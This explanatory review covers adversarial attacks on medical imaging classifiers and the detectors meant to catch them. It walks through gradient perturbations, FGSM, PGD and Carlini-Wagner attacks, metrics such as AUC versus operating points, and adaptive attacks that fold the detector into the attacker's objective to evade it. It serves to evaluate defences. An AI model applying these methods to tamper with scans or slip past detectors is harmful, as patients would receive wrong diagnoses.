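# Detection-rate requirements for adversarial input detectors in medical imaging AI

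## What the detectors do and how their errors are measured

Hospitals use AI systems to read X-rays, CT scans, retinal photographs and other medical images. A diagnostic model takes in an image and returns a finding, usually with a probability. Anyone who can alter the image before it reaches the model can often make the finding wrong, with changes too slight for a radiologist to see. An image altered this way is called an adversarial image. A detector tests each incoming image and either passes it or flags it as adversarial, so that the hospital can set aside the model's finding before anyone acts on it.

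Detectors err by missing adversarial images or by flagging unaltered ones. The rate of each error that a hospital should accept depends on how the attacks work, where they happen and how researchers count the errors.

### How a small change reverses an answer

*The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging* (Levy, Amit and colleagues, 2022) shows a chest X-ray that a diagnostic model classifies as healthy with 99.6% confidence. Next to it is the same X-ray with a faint noise pattern added. The two look alike, but the model classifies the altered one as pneumonia with 99.9% confidence.

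The attacker calculates the noise rather than choosing it at random. A neural network's answer depends on every pixel, and a standard calculation, the gradient, shows whether raising or lowering each pixel's value would make the answer more wrong. Developers use the same calculation to adjust the network during training, while the attacker leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the image.

An example with invented but plausible numbers shows why tiny steps are enough. A 224 by 224 image, a common input size, has 50,176 pixels. Suppose that changing one pixel from black to white shifts the model's internal score for pneumonia by 0.02, upwards for some pixels and downwards for others. An attacker who changes every pixel by only 1/255 of that range, in whichever direction raises the score, raises it by 50,176 × 0.02 / 255, or about 3.9. Under the usual conversion from score to probability,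 that raises the predicted probability of pneumonia from 12% to 87%. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out and typically shifts the score by about 0.02. Real networks are not this simple, but *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2018) reports a general belief that adversarial images exploit this kind of linear behaviour inside complicated models.

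Researchers who test a model or detector have to limit how much the attacker may change an image. This limit is called the perturbation budget, often written ε. It usually caps the change to any single pixel, though some tests cap the number of changed pixels or the overall distance between the original and altered images. A budget of 1/255 lets each pixel change by one step on a scale of 256 grey levels. *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI* (Gabriel and Yusuf, 2026) used a budget of 0.021, which is 2.1% of the intensity range, or about five grey levels. A simple one-step attack in that study lowered a chest X-ray model's accuracy from 89.3% to 62.0% on a small test set of 150 images.

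Stronger attacks can succeed with smaller changes to the image. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) attacked a model for diagnosing pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) that classified 93.99% of clean X-rays correctly. At a perturbation budget of 1/255, three of their four attacks reduced its accuracy to zero. The researchers note that attacks on models for everyday photographs often need more than 8/255.

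The budget is a testing convention, and a real attacker can change as much as will go unnoticed. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images*, Pal, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) dropped the fixed per-pixel cap and had an image-generating model redraw each X-ray to mislead the classifier. Three classifiers fell close to chance or below it. A clinician's reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the images in a task with one disease and for 73.8% in a task with many. The second figure suggests a weakness in the method, because where the clinician's reading changed too, the attack may have altered what the image shows, so the classifier's new answer is not clearly a mistake. The clinical check was also preliminary, and Pal and colleagues want to repeat it with several radiologists.

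### The path of an image, and what follows an alarm

A scanner writes its image to a file, typically in DICOM, the common standard for medical images. The file travels over the hospital network to the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), which stores it and serves it to the radiologists' workstations. The PACS often also forwards a copy to the computer that runs the diagnostic model, which may be in the hospital or in a vendor's cloud.

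Levy and colleagues map where an intruder could access the files. The intruder may get in through the internet, the hospital's Wi-Fi or physical access to the equipment. Depending on their position in the system, they can reach the output of one scanner, all new scans, the whole archive, or only the scans that one physician opens. The attacker doesn't have to be an intruder. Finlayson and colleagues describe a dermatologist who alters skin images so that an insurer's model approves unnecessary surgery, and an insurer that alters mildly positive retinal images to avoid paying for treatment. They also note that someone can tamper with an image before the file exists, for example by fixing a patterned sticker to the camera lens.

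A detector catches only what happens upstream of it, so it fits best at the end of this path, next to the diagnostic model. Many detectors also depend on the model. Those that Ma and colleagues tested take their input from the model's inner layers, so the model has to process the image before the detector can check it. For safety, the detector's result only needs to arrive before anyone uses the model's finding.

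The simplest response to an alarm is to withhold the classifier's answer, which is how the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes detection. The patient still needs a diagnosis, so the hospital can send the image to a radiologist, who reads it without the model's help. That works well when the alteration is invisible and harmless to a human reader, but it takes time, and the radiologist may have no way to tell whether the alarm was correct. Finlayson and colleagues add that an attacker can pick borderline cases, on which specialists disagree anyway.

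The other option is to obtain the image again. If the tampering happened between the archive and the model, fetching a fresh copy of the file may be enough. If it happened at the scanner or in the archive, the patient may have to come back for another scan, which for X-ray or CT means another dose of radiation. An attacker who still controls the network can alter the new image too. A false alarm can lead to the same repeat imaging and radiation as a true one, which is why the false-alarm rate matters so much.

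### What the attacker knows

A detection rate means little without a description of the attacker. For detectors, it is useful to distinguish three levels of attacker knowledge: only the task, the diagnostic model, or both the model and the detector.

Someone who knows only the task, such as screening a hospital's chest X-rays for pneumothorax, can train a substitute model on public images and build an attack against it. The attack often works on the hospital's model too. When Finlayson and colleagues built attacks on a separately trained copy, the target model's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 15.1% on chest X-rays and to 37.9% on skin images. Their copy shared the target model's architecture, which requires knowing slightly more than the task, but developers of medical models use so few standard architectures that an attacker could guess. Transferred attacks also work on newer kinds of model.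 *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) includes a case study on 100 chest X-rays in which they led large vision-language models (systems that take images and text together) to confident misdiagnoses.

An attacker who has the diagnostic model can compute its gradients directly. In the experiment by Finlayson and colleagues, attacks using these gradients reduced accuracy to 0%. Levy and colleagues consider such access realistic because diagnostic models are commercial products that an attacker can buy and take apart. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024) are more doubtful in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*. They consider it more realistic that an attacker can at most send images to the model and observe its answers.

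The best-informed attacker knows both the diagnostic model and the detector, and designs the image to get past both. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, call this a "perfect-knowledge" adversary. Their terms, which the later review *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) also uses, can mislead a newcomer because a "zero-knowledge" adversary has full access to the diagnostic model and lacks knowledge only of the detector. A "limited-knowledge" adversary knows the type of detector but doesn't have the trained copy. Levy and colleagues use nearly the same phrase for an attacker who doesn't have the diagnostic model.

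An attack on the diagnostic model alone, without regard to the detector, is a fixed attack. An adaptive attack aims to fool the model and pass the detector at the same time. Four fixed attacks recur throughout the literature:

- FGSM (fast gradient sign method) moves every pixel once, by the full budget, in the direction that increases the model's error.
- BIM (basic iterative method) does the same in many smaller steps and recalculates the direction each time.
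- PGD (projected gradient descent) starts from a random point within the budget, takes small steps and pulls the image back whenever it strays outside.
- Carlini-Wagner, or CW, searches for a small change that makes a wrong answer beat the right one by a chosen margin.

The four attacks differ considerably in strength. Ma and colleagues found that, at a budget of 0.3/255 on chest X-rays, the model classified 16.26% of images correctly under FGSM and 0.56% under PGD. The attacks' names describe only the search method, and any of the four becomes adaptive once the attacker includes the detector in the objective that the search optimizes.

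### Counting the errors

Most detectors compute a score for each image, with higher scores for more suspicious ones. Somebody then has to choose a threshold, above which the detector flags the image. Suppose that a laboratory tests a detector on 1,000 adversarial and 10,000 untampered images, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial images | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |
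| Untampered images | 150 | 9,850 | 10,000 |

The detection rate, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of adversarial images that the detector flags, here 920 of 1,000, or 92%. The false-alarm rate is the share of untampered images that it flags, here 150 of 10,000, or 1.5%, which corresponds to a specificity of 98.5%. The share of alarms that are true (the alarm precision) depends on both rates and on how common attacks are among the images that reach the detector (the attack prevalence).

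Lowering a detector's threshold catches more adversarial images but also flags more clean ones. The detection rate and false-alarm rate at a given threshold are together called an operating point. Levy and colleagues, for example, set one detector to flag 5% of clean scans. A detection rate is nearly useless without the false-alarm rate, because a detector that flags everything has a detection rate of 100%. Carlini and Wagner report that two detectors had to flag 40% of natural images to catch 70% of adversarial ones on CIFAR-10, a collection of small everyday photographs.

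An altered image that the detector misses does not always lead to a wrong diagnosis, because the model may still read it correctly. Robust accuracy with detection accounts for this by measuring the share of cases in which the model reads the clean image correctly and, for every alteration within the budget, either the model reads the altered image correctly or the detector flags it.

Many papers don't choose a threshold and instead report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false-alarm rate for all thresholds. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial image scores higher than a randomly chosen untampered one, so it is 100% for perfect separation and 50% for guessing. Ma and colleagues report their detectors' performance only as AUC, which is a fair way to compare methods in a laboratory. But a hospital has to run its detector at one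 threshold, and the AUC does not determine the detection rate or false-alarm rate at that threshold.

Two imaginary detectors, A and B, score the same 11,000 images. Detector A gives 980 of the adversarial images higher scores than any untampered image, but the other 20 get scores just like those of untampered images. Detector B gives 9,800 of the untampered images lower scores than any adversarial image, but the other 200, perhaps scans with pacemakers or motion blur, get scores just like those of adversarial images. For either detector, the AUC is 98% plus half of the remaining 2%, which makes 99%.

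If the hospital tolerates a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, or 10 of the 10,000 untampered images, detector A still catches 980 of the 1,000 adversarial images. Detector B's threshold has to rise until only 10 of the 200 awkward scans, or one in twenty, score above it. The adversarial images have the same spread of scores, so only one in twenty of them scores above it too, and detector B catches 50 of 1,000. The detection rates are 98% and 5%, even though the two detectors have the same AUC. If the hospital tolerated a false-alarm rate of 2%, the order would reverse, with detector B catching all 1,000 and detector A still catching 980.

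### The question and four answers to it

Views differ on what detection rate a detector should show, at what false-alarm rate and in what kind of test, before a hospital or a regulator relies on it. Some researchers regard the published detectors as accurate enough already, because these separate the well-known fixed attacks from clean scans almost perfectly. Others accept only rates from tests in which the attacker knows the detector and tries to get past it. A third view is that no single figure suits every use, and that the requirement should come from a risk analysis of the consequences of a miss and of a false alarm in each setting. A fourth is to protect the image instead, for instance with digital signatures, so that safety does not depend on a detector's score.

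## The view that published detectors are already accurate enough

Researchers who build detectors argue that attacks on medical images are easy to detect, and easier to detect than attacks on everyday photographs, because even a faint alteration can greatly change the numbers inside a diagnostic model. They add that a hospital can attach a detector to a model it already uses without changing the model.

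Detectors have the advantage of leaving the model unchanged, while the main alternative, adversarial training, requires retraining it on altered images. Li and Zhu, in *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Medical Images*, warn that this can significantly reduce a medical model's accuracy. Babuc, in *DAPHne* (2026), writes that the limits on deploying and validating clinical software often make regular retraining impractical.

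Detection can also work better than adversarial training. Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) compared the two defences in *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models for Cancer Imaging*, using test sets that were half clean and half adversarial. Without a defence, their mammography model classified 50.2% of the images correctly. Screening out flagged images raised this to 76.4%, matching the model's accuracy on clean mammograms, while adversarial training raised it to 66.6%. Both defences reached about 76% on lung CT, but adversarial training was more accurate on brain MRI, at 87.9% compared with 74.1% for detection.

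### Density of deep features

A neural network processes an image in a series of layers, each of which turns its input into a new list of numbers, called features. By the last few layers, a chest X-ray has become a list of perhaps a hundred or a thousand numbers. X-rays with the same finding have similar lists, so if each list is treated as a point in space, the points form clusters. The network gives an adversarial image the wrong finding, but the image's point tends to lie where there are few points from clean images.

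Kernel density measures how crowded the space around a new image is. The detector notes which finding the model gives, say pneumothorax, and compares the image's features with those of the training images that have this finding:

KD(x) = (1/|X_k|) × Σ exp(−‖z(x) − z(x′)‖² / σ²), summed over all x′ in X_k

Here z(x) is the feature list of the new image, X_k is the set of training images with finding k, and σ is a chosen distance that sets what counts as close. A training image at distance σ adds 0.37 to the sum, and one at 3σ adds about 0.0001. The score is therefore high only when many training images are close to the new one, and a low score is suspicious.

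Local intrinsic dimensionality, or LID, depends on how quickly the distances to an image's nearest neighbours grow:

LID(x) = −[(1/n) × Σ log(r_i / r_n)]⁻¹, summed over i = 1 to n

Here r_i is the distance to the i-th nearest of n neighbours. If the four nearest clean images are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, the LID is 1.7. If they are at 3.7, 3.8, 3.9 and 4, it is 26. In the second case no neighbour is close and all are about equally far away, which is typical of a point that has moved off its cluster. The detector calculates a LID score at every layer of the network and combines the scores.

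Ma and colleagues wrote in a 2019 preprint, later published in *Pattern Recognition*, that they believed they were the first to study the detection of adversarial medical images. They used FGSM, BIM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner to attack three models, which looked for diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, pneumothorax in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin images. They made adversarial copies of the images that the model had read correctly, trained detectors on part of the collection and tested them on the rest. Some detectors used kernel density or LID, while others gave the model's features directly to a standard classifier, either unchanged or rounded to a few levels. The table shows the lowest and highest AUC over the four attacks.

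| Detector | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 100% | 99.3–100% | 100% |
| LID | 94.2–99.6% | 78.4–96.9% | 64.8–95.9% |
| Features as they are | 99.97–100% | 99.97–100% | 98.7–99.8% |
| Rounded features | 98.9–99.95% | 87.6–99.2% | 86.5–95.5% |

Kernel density and the unrounded features stayed above 98% throughout. LID did much worse against FGSM, the weakest of the four attacks. Ma and colleagues note that kernel density and LID often fall below 80% against some attacks on everyday photographs.

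Ma and colleagues think attacks on medical images are easier to detect because a medical model has little to represent. A model for one disease responds to a small region of the image, so distortions elsewhere stand out. A network that recognizes a thousand kinds of everyday object responds to large parts of a photograph, so a slight distortion makes little difference to the overall pattern. Heat maps of the areas that drove each answer are consistent with this explanation. In a photograph of a cat, the attack shifted the model's focus from the ear to the face, while in medical images it shifted the focus from the lesion to areas unrelated to the diagnosis. Ma and colleagues acknowledge a weakness, suggesting that an attack that exploits the diseased region might produce features that look normal.

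They also report that a detector trained on one attack recognized the other three with an AUC of 100% on all three kinds of image. But they made the training and test attacks from the same images, which makes this result less impressive. On skin images, the detector that used unrounded features scored higher on unfamiliar attacks (100%) than on familiar attacks against new images (98.7% to 99.8%). This is probably because the unfamiliar attacks used images that were already in its training data.

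Detectors for everyday photographs have improved since then. *Dual-Domain Adaptive Input Perturbation Sensitivity for Adversarial Example Detection* (2026) reports an average AUC of about 98.6% on CIFAR-10 photographs against FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner. When set to catch 95% of attacks, the detector flagged 5% to 8% of clean photographs. *Securing IoT Vision Systems* (2025) reports more mixed results, with AUCs of 92% to almost 100% against FGSM and PGD but only 80% to 86% against Carlini-Wagner, which Ma and colleagues' best detectors caught easily. Attacks may still be easier to detect in medical images, but the difference looks smaller than it did in 2019.

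### Learning from clean images alone

The detectors that Ma and colleagues tested learn from examples of attacks. Li, Pan and Zhu (2020) object in *Defending against adversarial attacks on medical imaging AI system, classification or detection?* that this limits the detectors to known attacks. The alternative is to model clean images and flag anything that doesn't fit.

Li and Zhu did this for chest X-rays with a Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. They ran clean training images through the diagnostic model and recorded 1,024 features for each from the last hidden layer. From these they calculated the average feature list μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which captures how much each feature varies and which features vary together. A new image with features y then gets the score

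log p(y) = −½ × [(y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ) + log|Σ| + d log 2π]

where d is the number of features. Only the first term in the brackets depends on the image. It is the squared distance from the average clean image, and it gives more weight to deviations in directions where clean images hardly vary. (This is called the Mahalanobis distance.) The detector flags an image if its score is below a threshold that 95% of the clean training images pass.

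This threshold sets the false-alarm rate at about 5% before anyone has seen an attack. Li and Zhu tested the detector on 1,000 clean X-rays and 1,000 adversarial ones for each attack, with a perturbation budget of 0.02. They report the F1 score, which combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. It was 0.975 against BIM, PGD and a related attack called MIM, and 0.936 against FGSM. If the detector flagged 50 of the 1,000 clean images, as the threshold implies, it caught practically every BIM, PGD and MIM attack and about 92% of the FGSM attacks.

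Attacks were harder to detect when the attacker knew less about the diagnostic model. When Li and Zhu built the attacks on a substitute model, with a larger perturbation budget of 0.05, the F1 score against PGD fell to 0.903, which by the same arithmetic is a detection rate of about 86%. They attribute this to an attack made for one network causing less disturbance in the features of another. The transferred attack also did less harm, lowering the diagnostic model's average AUC from 82% on clean X-rays to 74%, compared with 62% under the direct attack.

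Li and Zhu also suggest that false alarms can have a small benefit. With the detector in place, the diagnostic model's AUC was 82.0% on a mixture of clean and adversarial X-rays, compared with 81.7% on clean X-rays alone. The clean images that the detector rejects may be unusual ones that the model classifies poorly. The difference is tiny, though, and patients whose scans the detector rejects still need someone to read them.

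A single Gaussian may not suit a model that distinguishes several diseases, so Li and colleagues fitted a mixture of Gaussians to each of four findings on retinal cross-sections. The area under the curve of alarm precision against detection rate was 0.852 with an ordinary diagnostic model and 0.973 after they retrained the model on altered images. The best result therefore required the retraining that detectors are supposed to avoid.

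Babuc also sets the threshold from clean images only, and states the resulting operating point. The detector is for images of cells and tissue, and combines two signals:

S(x) = α × g(x) + (1 − α) × (1 − c(x))

Here g(x) is the rescaled size of the gradient, which shows how sensitive the model is to small changes in the image, c(x) is the model's confidence in its answer, and α sets the weight of each signal. The threshold is the score that 98% of clean validation images stay below, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 2%. At that threshold, the detector caught 84.6% of FGSM attacks with a budget of 2/255, 89.8% of PGD attacks with a budget of 4/255, and 92.3% of PGD attacks with a budget of 8/255. It caught 81.6% of altered images made by a generative network.

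At the same false-alarm rate, LID caught between 76.8% and 84.9% of the FGSM and PGD attacks. Against FGSM, LID caught fewer attacks than Babuc's detector (76.8% versus 84.6%) even though it had a higher AUC (0.92 versus 0.90).

Babuc's score relies partly on attacks making the model less confident, which the altered X-ray that Levy and colleagues show did not do.

### Small changes and unfamiliar attacks

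Most of these tests used only one or a few perturbation budgets. Joel and colleagues varied the budget and found that it made a large difference. They trained five detectors on BIM attacks and tested them on lung CT, mammograms and brain MRI. Two of the detectors were complete image networks (ResNet and DenseNet), and three were simpler classifiers using extracted features.

At a perturbation budget of 0.004, about one grey level in 256, the ResNet detector classified 100% of the CT and mammography images and 90.0% of the MRI images correctly under PGD. The simpler detectors did poorly on mammograms. A random forest classified 67.1% of them correctly, where guessing would give 50%, although Ma and colleagues had got almost perfect results using the same type of classifier on features. Doubling the budget raised the random forest's accuracy to 78.9%. Below 0.004, detection became less reliable.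 Training on fainter attacks helped up to a point, but when the changes became too small, the detectors no longer learned to tell attacked images from clean ones.

These percentages are accuracies over equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, and Joel and colleagues don't report missed attacks and false alarms separately. An accuracy of 90% could mean that the detector caught 80% of attacks with no false alarms, or that it caught all of them and flagged 20% of clean images.

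Joel and colleagues argue that the faint attacks matter less because they rarely change the diagnosis. That may be true of their models, but Ma and colleagues' pneumothorax model lost nearly all its accuracy at a budget of 0.3/255, less than a third of the level at which Joel and colleagues' detectors began to work well. How faint an attack can be and still succeed depends on the diagnostic model, so a hospital would need to know this for its own model before dismissing the attacks that a detector misses.

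The other weakness is unfamiliar attacks. In *Attack-agnostic Adversarial Detection on Medical Data Using Explainable Machine Learning*, Watson and Al Moubayed tested kernel density on a different collection of chest X-rays, with a diagnostic model that looked for an enlarged heart. The detector classified 83% of images correctly under PGD and 84% under Carlini-Wagner. When they trained it on one of these attacks and tested it on the other, accuracy dropped to between 66% and 72%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the AUCs of Ma and colleagues, and the diagnostic models also differ, but the results are hard to reconcile with near-perfect detection that carries over to any attack.

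Watson and Al Moubayed's own detectors use SHAP values, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to the model's answer. A network trained on the SHAP values of clean and attacked images was 100% accurate on the attack used in its training. Its accuracy on the other attack was 55% or 65%, depending on which one it was trained on. Another version learned the normal pattern from clean images and used attacked ones only to set the cut-off. Its accuracy was between 85% and 88% on both attacks, which makes it the better choice for a hospital that can't predict the attack.

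X-rays that showed an enlarged heart made up 29% of the collection but 40% of those that the detectors trained on clean patterns got wrong. An overall false-alarm rate can hide this kind of imbalance, which matters because false alarms do the most harm when they delay the diagnosis of a patient who is ill.

### The change in the answer after random noise

A third kind of detector needs neither the inner layers of the diagnostic model nor any training. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks for Radiological Imaging* (October 2026), disturb the image slightly and check whether the model changes its answer. The procedure has four steps:

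1. Run the diagnostic model on the image and note the predicted probability of disease.
2. Add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, or 3% of the intensity range, and run the model again. Do this eight times and take the median.
3. Measure how far the probability has moved towards the opposite finding.
4. Flag the image if the shift exceeds θ, which is twice the standard deviation of the shifts seen in clean images.

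Random noise mostly cancels out, so it barely changes the model's output for a clean image. But the noise is several times stronger than the attacker's pattern and disrupts it, so the model usually returns to its original, correct finding. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska compared images before and after adding noise, using a similarity scale where 1 means identical. A chest X-ray scored 0.84, and the attack pattern on its own scored 0.14.

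Tests of the method used children's chest X-rays (pneumonia), brain MRI (tumours) and retinal photographs (any disease), with three standard networks as diagnostic models. The attacks were FGSM, BIM, PGD and DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that reverses the finding. The table gives the detection rate, followed by the false-alarm rate, averaged over the four attacks.

| Diagnostic model | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI | Retina |
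|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 99.1% / 2.5% | 97.9% / 2.2% | 93.0% / 4.3% |
| InceptionV3 | 96.3% / 3.7% | 98.1% / 1.8% | 93.7% / 4.4% |
| ViT-B16 | 92.2% / 4.0% | 94.1% / 2.2% | 89.0% / 2.3% |

Over all combinations, the mean detection rate was 94.8% at a mean false-alarm rate of 3.0%. That false-alarm rate is close to the roughly 2.3% expected from a threshold two standard deviations above the mean if scores are normally distributed. The lowest detection rate was 81.7%, for FGSM on retinal photographs with ResNet50V2. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska also report that their method beat a Mahalanobis-distance detector on every model, with fewer false alarms.

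If these rates held in a hospital, a detector would miss about one in 19 successful attacks and flag 3 in 100 unaltered images. Someone who thinks published detectors are accurate enough would ask for roughly this performance.

However, the test conditions were favourable. The researchers excluded images that the diagnostic model misread before any attack, and they discarded attacks that failed to change the finding. FGSM, for example, reversed only 71% of findings. Discarding failed attacks is defensible because they do no harm, but it means the 94.8% applies only to successful attacks on images that the model read correctly before the attack. The researchers also chose the noise level of 0.03 because it gave the best overall results on the test images. The best level for individual combinations of model and image type ranged from 0.02 to 0.05, and for DeepFool it was 0.01.

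A second analysis, of one model on chest X-rays, put the failed attacks back in and used a threshold set by hand. Among the 429 images for which the model's original prediction had been close to the truth, the detector flagged 98.0% of the attacked versions and 1.8% of the clean ones. The detection rate fell as less certain cases were added, to 93.8% for all images the model had originally read correctly and 86.1% for the full set of 624. The last drop comes from the 67 images the model had originally misread. The detector flagged only about 15 of these after the attack, because noise can't restore a correct answer that the model never gave.

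Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska suggest using the model's output only when the model is confident, which would bring detection back towards the higher figure. But they sort images by the model's prediction on the original image. A hospital that receives an altered image doesn't have the original, so it would have to rely on the model's confidence on the altered image, which the attacker can influence.

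The attacks also stopped as soon as the model's finding changed. This leaves an image close to the model's decision boundary, where a little noise can easily change the finding back. If an attacker continued until the model was confidently wrong, noise might well reverse fewer of the attacks, even if the attacker didn't know that a detector existed.

Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska go further and count "the inability to craft an adaptive attack" among the method's strengths. They argue that noise destroys information, so an attacker would need a pattern that survives noise, which is hard to make. They did not test this by trying to make one. Density-based detectors that looked just as strong against fixed attacks have failed once attackers designed attacks to evade them.

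## The view that only rates measured against an informed attacker count

A detection rate is an average over images that the testers chose. An average is good enough for most medical tests. A blood test that catches 95% of infections in a representative group of patients will catch about 95% of the next ones, because the infection doesn't adjust to the test. An attacker, however, can switch to attacks that the detector misses. Suppose a detector catches 99% of the images from each of four known attacks and none from a fifth. Its average over the five is 79%, but an attacker who finds the fifth attack will use only that one, and the detector will catch none of the attacker's images.

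On this view, a detection rate measured on FGSM, BIM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner images is little evidence of how the detector performs on anything else. Testers have to search for the images it handles worst, which requires giving them the detector and letting them optimize against it.

### Ten detectors and a new objective

The argument draws heavily on Carlini and Wagner's 2017 re-examination of ten detectors from seven recent papers. They tested the detectors on CIFAR-10 photographs and MNIST handwritten digits. Six of the ten did much worse than their developers had believed, even against an attack not designed to evade them. When Carlini and Wagner tailored the attack to each detector, all ten failed. Five added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

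The method is to put the detector into the attacker's objective. An ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack looks for an altered image x′ that minimizes

‖x′ − x‖² + c × ℓ(x′)

The first term is the squared overall distance from the original image x. The penalty ℓ shrinks as the model moves towards the answer that the attacker wants, and c sets the balance between the two. To get past a kernel density detector, Carlini and Wagner added another penalty:

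‖x′ − x‖² + c × [ℓ(x′) + ℓ₂(x′)], where ℓ₂(x′) = max(−log KD(x′) − m, 0)

KD is the crowding score from the previous section, and m is the median of −log KD over the training images. The new penalty falls to zero once the altered image lies in a more crowded region than half of the training images. A threshold strict enough to flag that image would also flag about half of all clean images.

On MNIST, this attack raised the average distance between original and altered digits from 2.05 to 3.81, a level at which people begin to notice the change. On CIFAR-10, the detector gave no protection. Ma and colleagues later got their near-perfect results on medical images when they tested the same kind of detector against only fixed attacks.

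Another of the ten detectors shows how easily a tester can stop too early. It ran the diagnostic network 30 times, switching off random parts of it each time, and flagged images on which the answers varied. Against two older attacks, it caught 96% of altered digits with a false-alarm rate below 1%. It still caught 60% under Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack. They traced the attack's weakness to an objective whose values varied too widely for the search to work. They then fixed the randomness in many copies of the network and looked for one alteration that fooled all of them. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times as large as before, but they were still invisible. Carlini and Wagner considered the detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

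Carlini and Wagner's attack averaged over many random draws during its search and produced alterations that survived random changes to the network. The same approach applies to noise in the image, so the result matters for the noise-based detector of Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, who doubt that anyone can make a pattern that survives noise.

### Adaptive tests that were too weak

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of new defences whose developers tested them against adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The defences did not become much stronger. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes how several defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, were broken shortly after acceptance.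 These defences had only hidden the gradients that attackers use.

Tramèr and colleagues then chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past all of them with existing techniques. Nearly all of the defences had been published with an adaptive test. Those tests had failed because their attacks were not tailored to the defences, as two of the detectors illustrate.

One defence used a set of detectors, one for each kind of object the model could name. An image passed if the detector for the model's answer accepted it. The developers' adaptive attack first fooled the model and then tried to raise the scores of all the other detectors at once. This wasted most of the permitted change, because only one detector has to accept the image. Tramèr and colleagues picked one wrong answer, fooled the model into giving it, and then tried to raise only that answer's detector score. They repeated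 this for every wrong answer and kept the best result. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, robust accuracy with detection fell from 30% to 11%. They had expected this defence to hold because its developers seemed to have done everything right.

The other detector, like that of Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, checked whether random noise changed the model's answer. Tramèr and colleagues report that an earlier defence based on this idea alone had already been broken in 2018. The newer detector therefore also flagged images too far from the model's decision boundary. Its developers tested it with an attack objective that combined four separate penalties, which are hard to minimize together. Their program also left out a standard step of PGD. The faulty attack succeeded only 8.5% of the time with one common objective, but 32% of the time with another that normally gives almost the same result. That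 gap led Tramèr and colleagues to the missing step.

They conclude that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs an attack designed for it. This is a problem for the view that only rates from adaptive attacks count, because those rates depend on the tester's skill. A better attack can always lower the measured rate, so it is an upper limit on the detector's performance against the best attack, though a much tighter one than a rate from fixed attacks.

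The guidelines did raise standards. *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning* (2024) reports that far fewer weak defences attract attention than before, and newer work such as *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) includes an attack that accounts for the detector.

Developers who seriously attack their own detectors now report much lower detection rates than those in the previous section. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second model to check the first model's answers, using attacks aimed at both. They tested it on three datasets of everyday images with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The second model caught 39% to 47% of the PGD attacks that targeted it at a 5% false-alarm rate, and 22% to 29% at a 1% rate.

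The detector's results varied widely against a Carlini-Wagner attack, which limits the overall change to an image instead of the change to each pixel. At a 5% false alarm rate, it caught 62% of attacks on one collection but only 2.7% and 2.4% on the other two. Flagging images at random would have caught 5%. The AUCs on those two collections, 65% and 72%, were still well above chance.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

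Theory also gives a reason to expect low rates. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that a detector that withstands all attacks up to a given size can be turned into a classifier that classifies images correctly under all attacks up to half that size. Robust classification remains unsolved after years of work, so a claim of near-perfect detection deserves as much suspicion as a claim of near-perfect robust classification.

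The proof treats the diagnostic model and its detector as one system f. For any image, f returns either a finding or a flag, written ⊥. Let x be a clean image with correct finding y, and let d measure the distance between two images. The robust risk with detection is the probability that f fails on a random clean image or on some permitted alteration of it:

R_det(ε) = P[ f(x) ≠ y, or f(x̂) is neither y nor ⊥ for some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε ]

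It equals one minus the robust accuracy with detection. A flag on a clean image counts as a failure, so a detector can't do well by flagging everything. For a classifier g that has no option to flag, the robust risk is stricter:

R(ε) = P[ g(x̂) ≠ y for some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε ]

Tramèr's theorem is that if R_det(ε) = β for f, there is a classifier g with R(ε/2) ≤ β. The classifier g handles an incoming image x̂ as follows:

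1. Run f on x̂. If f returns a finding, return that finding.
2. If f flags x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that f does not flag, and return the finding for that image.
3. If there is no such image, guess.

If f is robust on a clean image x and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to x̂, any finding f returns for x̂ is correct, because f makes no unflagged mistakes within ε of x.

If f flags x̂, the search in step 2 always succeeds, because the original image x is within ε/2 of x̂ and f doesn't flag it. The search may return a different image x′, but x′ is also within ε/2 of x̂, so it is within ε of x. Since f did not flag x′, f's finding for x′ must be correct. The classifier g is therefore right wherever f is robust, and it fails on at most a share β of images.

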